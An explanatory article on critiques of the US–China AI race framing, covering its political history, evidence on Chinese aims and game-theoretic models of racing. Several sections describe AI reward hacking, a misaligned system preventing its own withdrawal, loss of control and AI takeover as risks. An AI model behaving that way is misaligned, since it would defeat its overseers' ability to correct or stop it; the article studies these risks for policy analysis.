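# Critiques of the US–China AI Race Framing

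## What is the US–China AI race framing, and who objects to it?

The US–China AI race framing describes artificial intelligence (AI) development as a contest that either the United States or China will win. It took hold in American politics after 2017, and both Republicans and Democrats use it. Officials and executives have used it to argue for limits on chip sales to China, bigger military budgets and lighter regulation at home. Critics doubt that China is running such a race, that the winner could control what it had built, or that AI development has a finish line.

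Several of these doubts depend on what AI might become. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because AI that can do AI research could help build a better successor, which could then do the same. The first country to go through this process might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival.

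Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals other than those its developers intended. It already happens on a small scale. Developers train AI partly by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to get the reward. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment does not always lead to loss of control, since a developer can withdraw a chatbot that cheats on its tasks. The worry is a misaligned system capable enough to prevent its own withdrawal.

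The White House has recently been using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, as *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) mentions in passing. This is confusing because the word keeps its narrower meaning in the debate over racing.

### Three contests with one name

"The AI race" can mean any of three contests. One is a commercial contest over whose chips, models and software the rest of the world uses. David Sacks, until recently the White House's lead adviser on AI, took this view when he said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The journalist Yi-Ling Liu quotes him in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 Transformer article on the framing's history. According to Phenomenal World (2025), exporting that stack had become the Trump administration's priority by October 2025.

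The military contest is over weapons, cyberattacks and how fast armed forces adopt AI. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, warned that a Chinese lead would strengthen China's weapons and its cyberattacks on American industry (quoted in Elgan, 2026, *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*).

Another version of the framing is a race to be first to AGI or superintelligence. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society summarizes the view that whoever gets there first wins a permanent advantage, so the United States should accelerate as hard as it can and deny China chips. Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that many American policymakers and think tanks hold the same belief.

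The distinction matters because the contests call for different policies. Selling China advanced chips helps a rival in a race to AGI, but refusing to sell them pushes Chinese customers towards Chinese suppliers, which hurts American firms in a race for market share. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has argued that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world, while Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has argued for tighter controls, and both can claim to be beating China. Evidence of one contest also doesn't establish another. American and Chinese firms plainly compete for customers, but we can infer little from that about whether Beijing is trying to build superintelligence first.

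### How the framing took hold

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence circles noticed at once. The following year Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. His prepared talking points also included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* notes that the institute's 2019 report had already identified the "AI arms race" as an idea gaining currency, with its loudest proponents in the technology industry and the US defence establishment.

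The idea gained official backing in 2021. The National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was unprepared for China's progress. It called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), these limited China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and related technical support.

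According to Yi-Ling Liu, worry about AGI partly motivated the controls from the start, and it grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. Officials adopted the ideas that AGI would come soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

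President Trump kept the race language in his second term but changed the goal. On the day of his inauguration in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled American ones, apparently with a small fraction of the computing power. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, said people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. DeepSeek had trained the model on H800 chips, which Nvidia had deliberately weakened to comply with US export rules. Liu and Widder compared how officials and internet users in both countries talked about R1. In their account, American officials took the result as evidence of leaks and a reason for more controls, while Chinese state media took it as proof that the blockade had failed.

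Trump's AI Action Plan followed that summer and opens by describing the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". It called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster building of data centres and wide adoption of American technology abroad. The plan kept the language of a race, but AGI, which many Biden officials had seen as the goal, had by then become less important to the White House. The adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction".

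President Trump was still using the race framing in September 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. When a reporter asked Trump about this the next day, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, Associated Press). The same month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Washington, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." Neither man made clear in these remarks which contest he meant. Bessent's position was also less absolute than his remark suggests, since by 3 October he was criticising AI "alarmism" while conceding that more cooperation with China was desirable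 (International Business Times, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*).

### Who used the framing, and for what

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim examined the industry's part in this history in *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), the study the Transformer article draws on. They trace the China argument through advertisements, industry papers, congressional hearings and lobbying campaigns, alongside the policies and contracts that the people making it wanted. This method can establish who made the argument, when, and what they were asking for, but it cannot measure how much the argument influenced any particular decision.

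The *New Yorker* reported that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". The defence suppliers Palantir, which sells data software to armed forces, and Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, had more success pressing for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. The Defense Department's AI budget request more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

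In 2024, opponents of AI regulation used the China argument against California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have required AI companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. It is hard to say how much the China argument contributed, because the industry also widely used economic arguments about innovation, as Responsible Statecraft noted. Its reporting suggests that appeals to national security work better in Washington than in a state capital.

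OpenAI's 2025 submission to the US government on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal. OpenAI uses competition with China to argue for building data centres faster, putting more AI into government, and relaxing copyright limits on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also both wanted a partnership with government on security, including federal agencies able to assess powerful AI systems quickly.

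These cases are a good reason to be suspicious of the framing, but they do less to show that it is wrong. A drug company profits when people believe its drug works, and sometimes the drug does work. When a speaker stands to gain, a claim that rests on their word alone, as Altman's did in 2017, should be discounted and checked against independent evidence. Rendall and colleagues point out that groups with privileged information and something to gain have exaggerated foreign threats before, though they also think some promoters of the AI race probably believe in it.

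David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites estimates that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Anyone can check these estimates, regardless of whom they benefit. Feith uses them to argue that chips are China's weak point and that Washington should keep up the pressure. Critics could equally use them to question whether a country so short of chips is close to winning a race to superintelligence.

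Judging arguments by their backers' interests would also count against the critics. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the centre where Yi-Ling Liu is a resident journalist, and Hashim, who co-wrote the study, edits Transformer. The foundation gave OpenAI $30 million under its old name, and funded two of the research institutions that, according to the article, appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China and AGI. Because the foundation has supported both people who helped build the race framing and people who now attack it, its funding is a poor guide to who is right.

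The role of technology companies only partly explains the race framing. *When the Chips Are Down* puts these firms at the centre, but a review of earlier literature, *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, finds that the main driver is securitisation. Officials and policy commentators have come to treat AI as a matter of national security because it has both military and civilian uses. The events of September 2026 fit that finding, since the president still invoked the race just after three of the industry's best-known leaders had endorsed slowing down.

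### Three kinds of critic

Few critics deny that the two countries compete. Graylin says the competition and its risks are real. Verity Harding, who directs the Cambridge project behind the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), considers competition inevitable. Harding objects that calling it an arms race encourages nationalism and leaves less room for collaboration.

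Some critics argue that the framing misdescribes China. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes this case in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warns that American policymakers are relying on an increasingly unrealistic picture of Chinese priorities. This objection is factual, so evidence about Chinese policy and spending could confirm or refute it, and a change in Chinese policy could make it outdated.

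Critics who fear loss of control would object even if China were racing as fast as it could. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race rewards whoever takes the least care and leaves less time for work on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend. On this view, it matters little which country reaches superintelligence first if nobody can control it.

A third group denies that AI competition has a finish line. Johannes Späth of the Austrian Institute for International Affairs subtitled his piece in *The Great AI Game* "The Race That Isn't One" (Späth, 2026). Elgan argues that advances spread wherever they start, through openly released models, the copying of American systems' abilities, the movement of researchers, and theft, so faster progress in the United States also speeds up China. In the Cambridge collection, Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, special envoys for the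 2025 Paris AI summit, reject the idea of a race and want governments to judge AI policy by its public benefits.

Some critics combine these objections. Elgan also worries about misalignment, and Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing. But the fear of losing control is hard to reconcile with the belief that there is no finish line, because they rest on different forecasts. Critics who fear losing control take superintelligence seriously as a possible end point, which puts them closer to the race's promoters than to many other critics. Those who see no finish line mostly expect AI to spread and improve as earlier technologies did, with no moment at which one country has won. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) treats the fear of uncontrollable superintelligence and the call to win the race as rival stories, and questions both.

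Treating AI as one more general-purpose technology could leave governments badly unprepared if superintelligence is coming. But warnings about superintelligence lend support to the belief in an all-or-nothing prize, which is a mistake if it is not coming. The two objections cannot simply be combined, but they can work as alternatives, so that either the race has no finish line or crossing it first does the winner no good. Neither objection covers a superintelligence that its makers can control and that gives them lasting dominance. Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had this possibility in mind in 2024 when they argued for an American lead.

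## Is China racing to superintelligence, and could talk of a race start one?

People who want the United States to reach superintelligence first usually assume that China is trying to do the same, or soon will be. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, disputes this and thinks the assumption could become self-fulfilling. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, his 2018 paper with the philosopher Stephen Cave, distinguishes three dangers. Race rhetoric can do harm even when nobody is racing. An actual race would do further harm, and so might victory, because the winner would hold the power everyone had competed for.

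Critics who make this argument have to show both that talk of a race misdescribes China and that it could start one. The evidence about China's aims is much better than the evidence that American talk could change them.

### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

In the 2025 preprint of *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, published as a book chapter in 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He writes that the stronger versions of the race story come almost exclusively from the West and do not match how China talks about AI or develops it. He concludes that the idea of the US and China racing for global dominance started as a fiction and in important respects still is one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the preprint at length.

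In the more specific version that Rendall and colleagues quote, the chapter calls it a fiction that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and means to turn it into lasting geopolitical dominance. To refute the chapter's claim, a critic would have to show that Beijing wants superintelligence and sees it as a route to dominance. Evidence that Chinese firms want more customers, or that the army wants better drones, would not be enough.

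Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts much of what the race's promoters believe. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke call rivalry over AI inevitable for now. They also think American companies are racing each other to AGI and using China as the justification. In the preprint, he considers it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. On that question he is closer to Aschenbrenner than the preprint's title suggests, and their main disagreement is about China.

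Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous for several reasons. Describing AI as too powerful for a rival to possess gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety. Officials may also act on very different ideas of the stakes, with some pursuing lasting dominance while others think they are keeping up in an important but ordinary technology. He asks whether mutually assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed, could have worked if decision makers had disagreed about what nuclear weapons do. The fiction might also come true if enough American talk of dominance persuades China to compete for it.

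### What Beijing has said and done

The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Yi-Ling Liu's article in Transformer. Like China's 2015 Internet+ programme, it aims to spread a technology through existing industries. Its goals are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI only in a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Liu takes this cautious wording to mean that the government has not committed to any approach. The Chinese term is also less loaded than the English one, since it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

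The government's actions are consistent with these documents. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of major investment in an AGI project modelled on the Manhattan Project. Liu found no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would need. An April 2025 law promised private companies stronger protection, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke read as a sign that the state was relaxing its control.

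Beijing also encourages companies to publish their models for anyone to download. In *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article for the state-run Global Times, Chen and Gu (2026) celebrate the open release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters. If Beijing expected the best model to decide who dominates the world, it would have good reason to keep that model secret.

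The investment figures are less convincing than they look. Liu points out that Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. But the comparison is between one Chinese start-up and one of the best-funded American ones, and it leaves out companies such as Alibaba that can pay for AI from their other businesses. Amadori and colleagues also cite the state-owned Bank of China's announced commitment of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) to AI and robotics. American spending is probably still far higher, since US companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres.

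Low spending is also weak evidence about what China wants. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If those shortages explain the low spending, it could rise once the labs have more of both.

China's lack of a centralised computing effort does not by itself show that it isn't racing to AGI. The US government has not pooled the country's computing power for an AGI project either, although a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme in 2024. The American race is between companies, so if OpenAI and Anthropic count as racing, whether China is racing also depends on what Chinese companies are doing.

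### What Chinese companies want

The chief executives of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want AGI, and Alibaba's has called it the company's primary objective. In 2026 Chinese developers also began talking openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI and might soon reach superintelligence. Jacques Thibodeau (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

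Thibodeau's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, and he warns that this could change quickly. The companies also disagree about how to reach AGI. Several prominent Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, argue that true AGI must have a body and interact with the physical world. On this view, training larger language models would not be enough to reach AGI.

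Some Chinese companies are racing to AGI, though with much less money and computing power than their American rivals. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim holds up better for the government, which has neither made AGI a national priority nor organised a project to build it.

### The *Qiushi* article

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Thibodeau reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. However, the article may express the journal's own view rather than signal a change of policy. It does not call for slowing down, and some Chinese readers read the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as "intelligence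 burst".

The cautious reading looks safer for now, because Party outlets have kept up their older themes. In May, Yu Xiaohui (2026), the head of a state research institute, wrote in the same journal that Xi Jinping regards faster AI development as a strategic question for China. Ten days after the November warning, People's Daily's *The intelligent economy* (2026) presented AI as a driver of economic development.

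Even so, the article matters to the argument about racing, and it could support either side. Leaders who fear losing control of AI have a reason to be careful and to cooperate. But they would only fear this if they thought an intelligence explosion was possible, and American advocates of racing start from the same premise. Until now, Beijing's apparent lack of interest in superintelligence has been some of the best evidence that China was not racing to build it. If Beijing becomes interested, critics of the race framing will need evidence that Chinese leaders are more afraid of superintelligence than tempted by it.

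Public documents are unlikely to show whether China is racing to superintelligence. A five-year plan sets out what the leadership wants from officials and companies, but not what the leadership discusses in private, what the armed forces fund in secret, or how Beijing would react to proof that superintelligence was close. Nobody reading American government publications in 1943 would have learned about the Manhattan Project. A large Chinese programme would be hard to hide, because it would need enormous data centres and chips that China is short of, but a small one could exist without outsiders knowing.

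The public record also allows less reassuring readings. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* describes a leadership that wants global supremacy in AI but might fall short because of the Party's caution and love of control. This differs from Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of how ambitious Beijing is. But supremacy in AI could mean better factories, exports and weapons, none of which requires superintelligence.

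### How talk could start a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold, even if it is not racing now. The mechanism is a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind. It would have four steps:

1. American leaders say that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else, and that the United States intends to be first.
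2. Chinese leaders take this as a threat.
3. They start a state programme to get there first, or at least not to be left behind.
4. Americans see the programme, conclude that they were right all along, and speed up.

Neither government has to be aggressive for this to happen. Each could sincerely regard its own programme as defensive.

**The American claim.** This step has already happened. One example is Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, written two years before he called for the industry to slow down. Amodei described a strategy in which allied democracies would develop AI quickly while denying rivals the chips they need. Authoritarian countries could then become democracies and share in the economic benefits, or face a superior military. Chinese leaders could reasonably read this as a plan to end Communist Party rule.

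The evidence of Chinese alarm is mixed, and little of it concerns superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues cite reports that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, fearing they might reveal secrets or become bargaining chips. After President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", the analyst Mei Yang (2026) wrote that Washington was turning AI into a project of national strategic competition.

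The strongest language comes from the military. In a November commentary for the army's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, Zhang Xicheng (2026) argued that China has "no choice" but to strive to be first, because anyone who falls even slightly behind will struggle to catch up. This is hard to reconcile with Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that strong race stories are almost exclusively Western. However, Zhang was writing about AI on the battlefield and attributed the urgency to recent wars, not to American leaders' statements about superintelligence.

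Other Chinese reactions have been calm. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to the new term. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the scholar Jiang Yuhao responded to the name change by questioning whether AI had raised productivity much outside the technology sector. Rendall and colleagues, citing Ó hÉigeartaigh, suggest that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An American claim to be close to a decisive advantage will frighten only people who think such an advantage is possible. If the *Qiushi* article is a sign that Chinese leaders are starting to think it is, such claims could cause more alarm in future.

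Race talk may also weaken the people in China who argue for caution. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan. At a meeting there, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for those in China advocating safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but if it is right, race talk could make a race more likely even if no one in Beijing panics.

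There is no public evidence of a Chinese programme to race to superintelligence. This is a problem for critics who argue both that China is not racing and that American race talk could make it race, because the evidence for the first claim is also evidence that nearly a decade of such talk has not had that effect. They can reply that talk of AGI and permanent dominance only became common in Washington after ChatGPT, and that governments take time to respond. This is plausible, but it means the self-fulfilling prophecy is a forecast that has not yet been observed.

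War games cannot show whether talk of a race would start one. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game called Intelligence Rising, in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China and the moderator then announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. This was the moderator's judgement about how Beijing would behave, and it was a response to a chip ban rather than to talk of a race. In reality, the United States has combined such talk with export controls, so if China did start a superintelligence programme, it would be hard to tell which had provoked it.

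Americans have often treated Chinese AI activity as proof of a race without waiting for China to start a superintelligence programme. They did so after China's 2017 AI plan and again when DeepSeek released R1. Altman's unsupported warning of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" also dates from 2017. Ordinary Chinese progress is evidently enough to increase American fears.

### The German bomb

In 2022 Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl used the Manhattan Project to warn policymakers about claims of new arms races. In 1939 Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since scientists in Germany had discovered nuclear fission only months before. But in 1942 German officials concluded that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war and kept their project small, while the United States greatly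 expanded its own.

By late 1944 an Allied mission had captured papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

The Manhattan Project shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can help start an enormous programme, and that the programme can continue after the mistake is discovered. It does not show that talk provokes a rival. The project was secret, and Germany never responded to it. The Soviet Union did respond, but to the weapon rather than to talk of a race, first after its spies reported on the American work and then on a much larger scale after Hiroshima.

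Advocates of racing can point out that in 1942 the Americans could not be sure what Germany was doing, and that underestimating a real German atomic programme could have been disastrous. The precedent is a better argument for continually checking what a rival is doing, and being willing to stop racing, than for assuming the rival is harmless.

### Would there be a race anyway?

The usual objection to Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning is that a race would happen whatever anyone said. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) attributes the AI race to competitive pressure, which makes companies and countries feel they must build and deploy AI quickly to survive. Chinese companies did not need Washington to tell them that AGI could be valuable. If AI keeps improving, what it can do may also lead Chinese leaders to believe in superintelligence. Beijing published its plan to lead the world in AI before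 the race framing took hold in American politics, so American talk did not start the rivalry.

This argument is largely right about companies, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke would agree that American firms are already racing each other, but it is less convincing about governments. A company that falls behind loses customers and perhaps goes bankrupt, whereas a government that expects permanent subjugation may accept far greater sacrifices and dangers to avoid it. A government can't tell from commercial pressure alone which of these situations it is in. As Rendall and colleagues point out, Washington has behaved inconsistently, talking about a race while allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

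American rhetoric probably matters most while Chinese leaders are still deciding what they think about superintelligence. If they already believed it would bring lasting dominance, they would have reason to race whatever Americans said, and if they thought it was fantasy, they could ignore the talk. The *Qiushi* article suggests that at least some people close to the leadership now take the possibility seriously and see it primarily as a danger. American promises to dominate the world with superintelligence give them a reason to see it as a weapon.

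## Could the United States or China win a race to superintelligence?

If China did start racing, either country's ability to win would depend on whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology like electricity or becomes superintelligence. People who want the United States to race are betting on a superintelligence that is controllable and decisive.

### If AI is an ordinary technology

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that no country won an electricity race. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power between countries did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. Alexander says much the same about cars and computers. Even military technologies usually work this way. When the United States built stealth bombers, its rivals' bombers were only slightly worse.

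Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample, and an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also cites them. Alexander accepts this exception because a country either has the bomb or does not. But the American monopoly lasted only four years, and the United States did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb.

AI would resemble the bomb only if it improved itself extremely fast after passing some threshold. Alexander points out that nobody would then have time to check whether it still did what they wanted. He says some advocates of racing contradict themselves by treating AI as too ordinary for alignment to matter but too important to delay.

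The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, give an example of Elgan's point that faster American progress also speeds up China. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The company kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, capital and know-how that is hard to write down, whereas AI advances spread more easily. But the best AI also needs chips made with those lithography machines, so part of the American lead may be harder to copy than the software.

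Another objection is that there are too many contests for one country to win them all. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the United States could keep the best models while China spreads cheaper ones around the world and puts AI into more robots and factories. Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*.

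Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having, but not worth abandoning the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to drugs and cars. Their argument is most vulnerable on AI self-improvement, where they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of a self-improvement cycle are arguably visible already, because AI agents do so much of the engineering at AI companies. If that cycle speeds up sharply, the history of electricity will be a poor guide to AI.

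### If AI becomes superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI will not stop at the human level. In the board game Go, AI went from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one to the best in a year. MIRI thinks a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that its pursuit of them would be lethal.

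American and Chinese companies train their models in broadly similar ways, so if MIRI is right, it doesn't matter which of them builds superintelligence first. Many experts are less certain than MIRI. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or higher.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who runs an AI safety group at MIT, makes a related argument against the strategy Amodei proposes in *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which an "entente" of democracies would race ahead of its rivals. *The Hopium Wars* (2024) distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. Tegmark considers the AGI race a suicide race because he thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He used the phrase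 again in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), after the congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI.

Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree with Tegmark that AI could escape human control, but they disagree with him about how likely that is. Someone who thinks permanent authoritarian rule is much more likely than loss of control could accept most of Tegmark's argument and still want to race.

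### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take no position on how hard superintelligence would be to control. They start from two assumptions that they think anyone who wants to race must make:

- Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons.
- States are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care above all about their own survival.

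They argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is self-defeating, because a country would have to get past three dangers to win.

If an American project threatened to neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack it before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres that it hoped would not escalate. Katzke and Futerman give three reasons China might not attack, and each weakens the case for racing. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide the project, but its size would make that very hard. Or China might expect to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety. China might also steal the results by spying, which would erase the American lead. If it could not, it would be more tempted to attack.

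**Loss of control.** An AI able to defeat every other country's armed forces could presumably defeat its owner's too. Katzke and Futerman also argue that only a sudden leap in capability would be decisive, since rivals could match or disrupt gradual progress. A sudden leap would leave very little time to develop new ways to control the AI.

The company, project leader or officials in charge of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over the rest of their own country as over its enemies, which would make a coup much easier. A US project could therefore end democracy in the United States, even if it was meant to protect democracy from China.

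Because of these dangers, Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma. They reject the common comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Neither would break an agreement to hold back, since that would cut its own score from 10 to 2, but neither wants to be the only one holding back.

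These numbers illustrate the argument but do not prove it. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a rational government would race. The government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise, which it considers just as bad, so racing looks like the smaller risk. An agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would make racing the larger risk, so the choice depends heavily on whether such an agreement is possible.

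Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would provoke an attack. It is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over apparently harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion could make an attack more likely. They also describe dangers that do not require superintelligence. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win, and a state falling behind might let AI make nuclear launch decisions.

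The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence. If he is right, China would have less reason to attack an American project, but the United States would also have less reason to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that winning would not be safe even if the winner solved alignment. They list five catastrophic risks:

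1. Misaligned AI takes over.
2. Someone uses obedient AI to seize power.
3. A country starts a war to stop its rival's project.
4. Repeated disruptions cause societies to collapse.
5. Competition leads people to hand power to AI systems little by little.

Alignment by itself removes only the first of these. Removing the others also requires laws, treaties and institutions, which a race would leave too little time to build. Racing would also hurt alignment research. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them.

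### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of the pressure to cut corners in *Racing to the Precipice*, released as a report in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so each team can speed up by being less careful.

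The winner's AI works with probability *s*, in which case the outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* stands for enmity. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. To overtake, the runner-up has to lower its safety to just under *s* − *D*, where *s* is the leader's safety. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal when *s* = *D*/*e*. If the leader is any more careful than that, the runner-up does better by overtaking, so the leader settles on *D*/*e*, or on complete safety if *D*/*e* is 1 or more. For a lead of 0.3, this gives:

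| Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |

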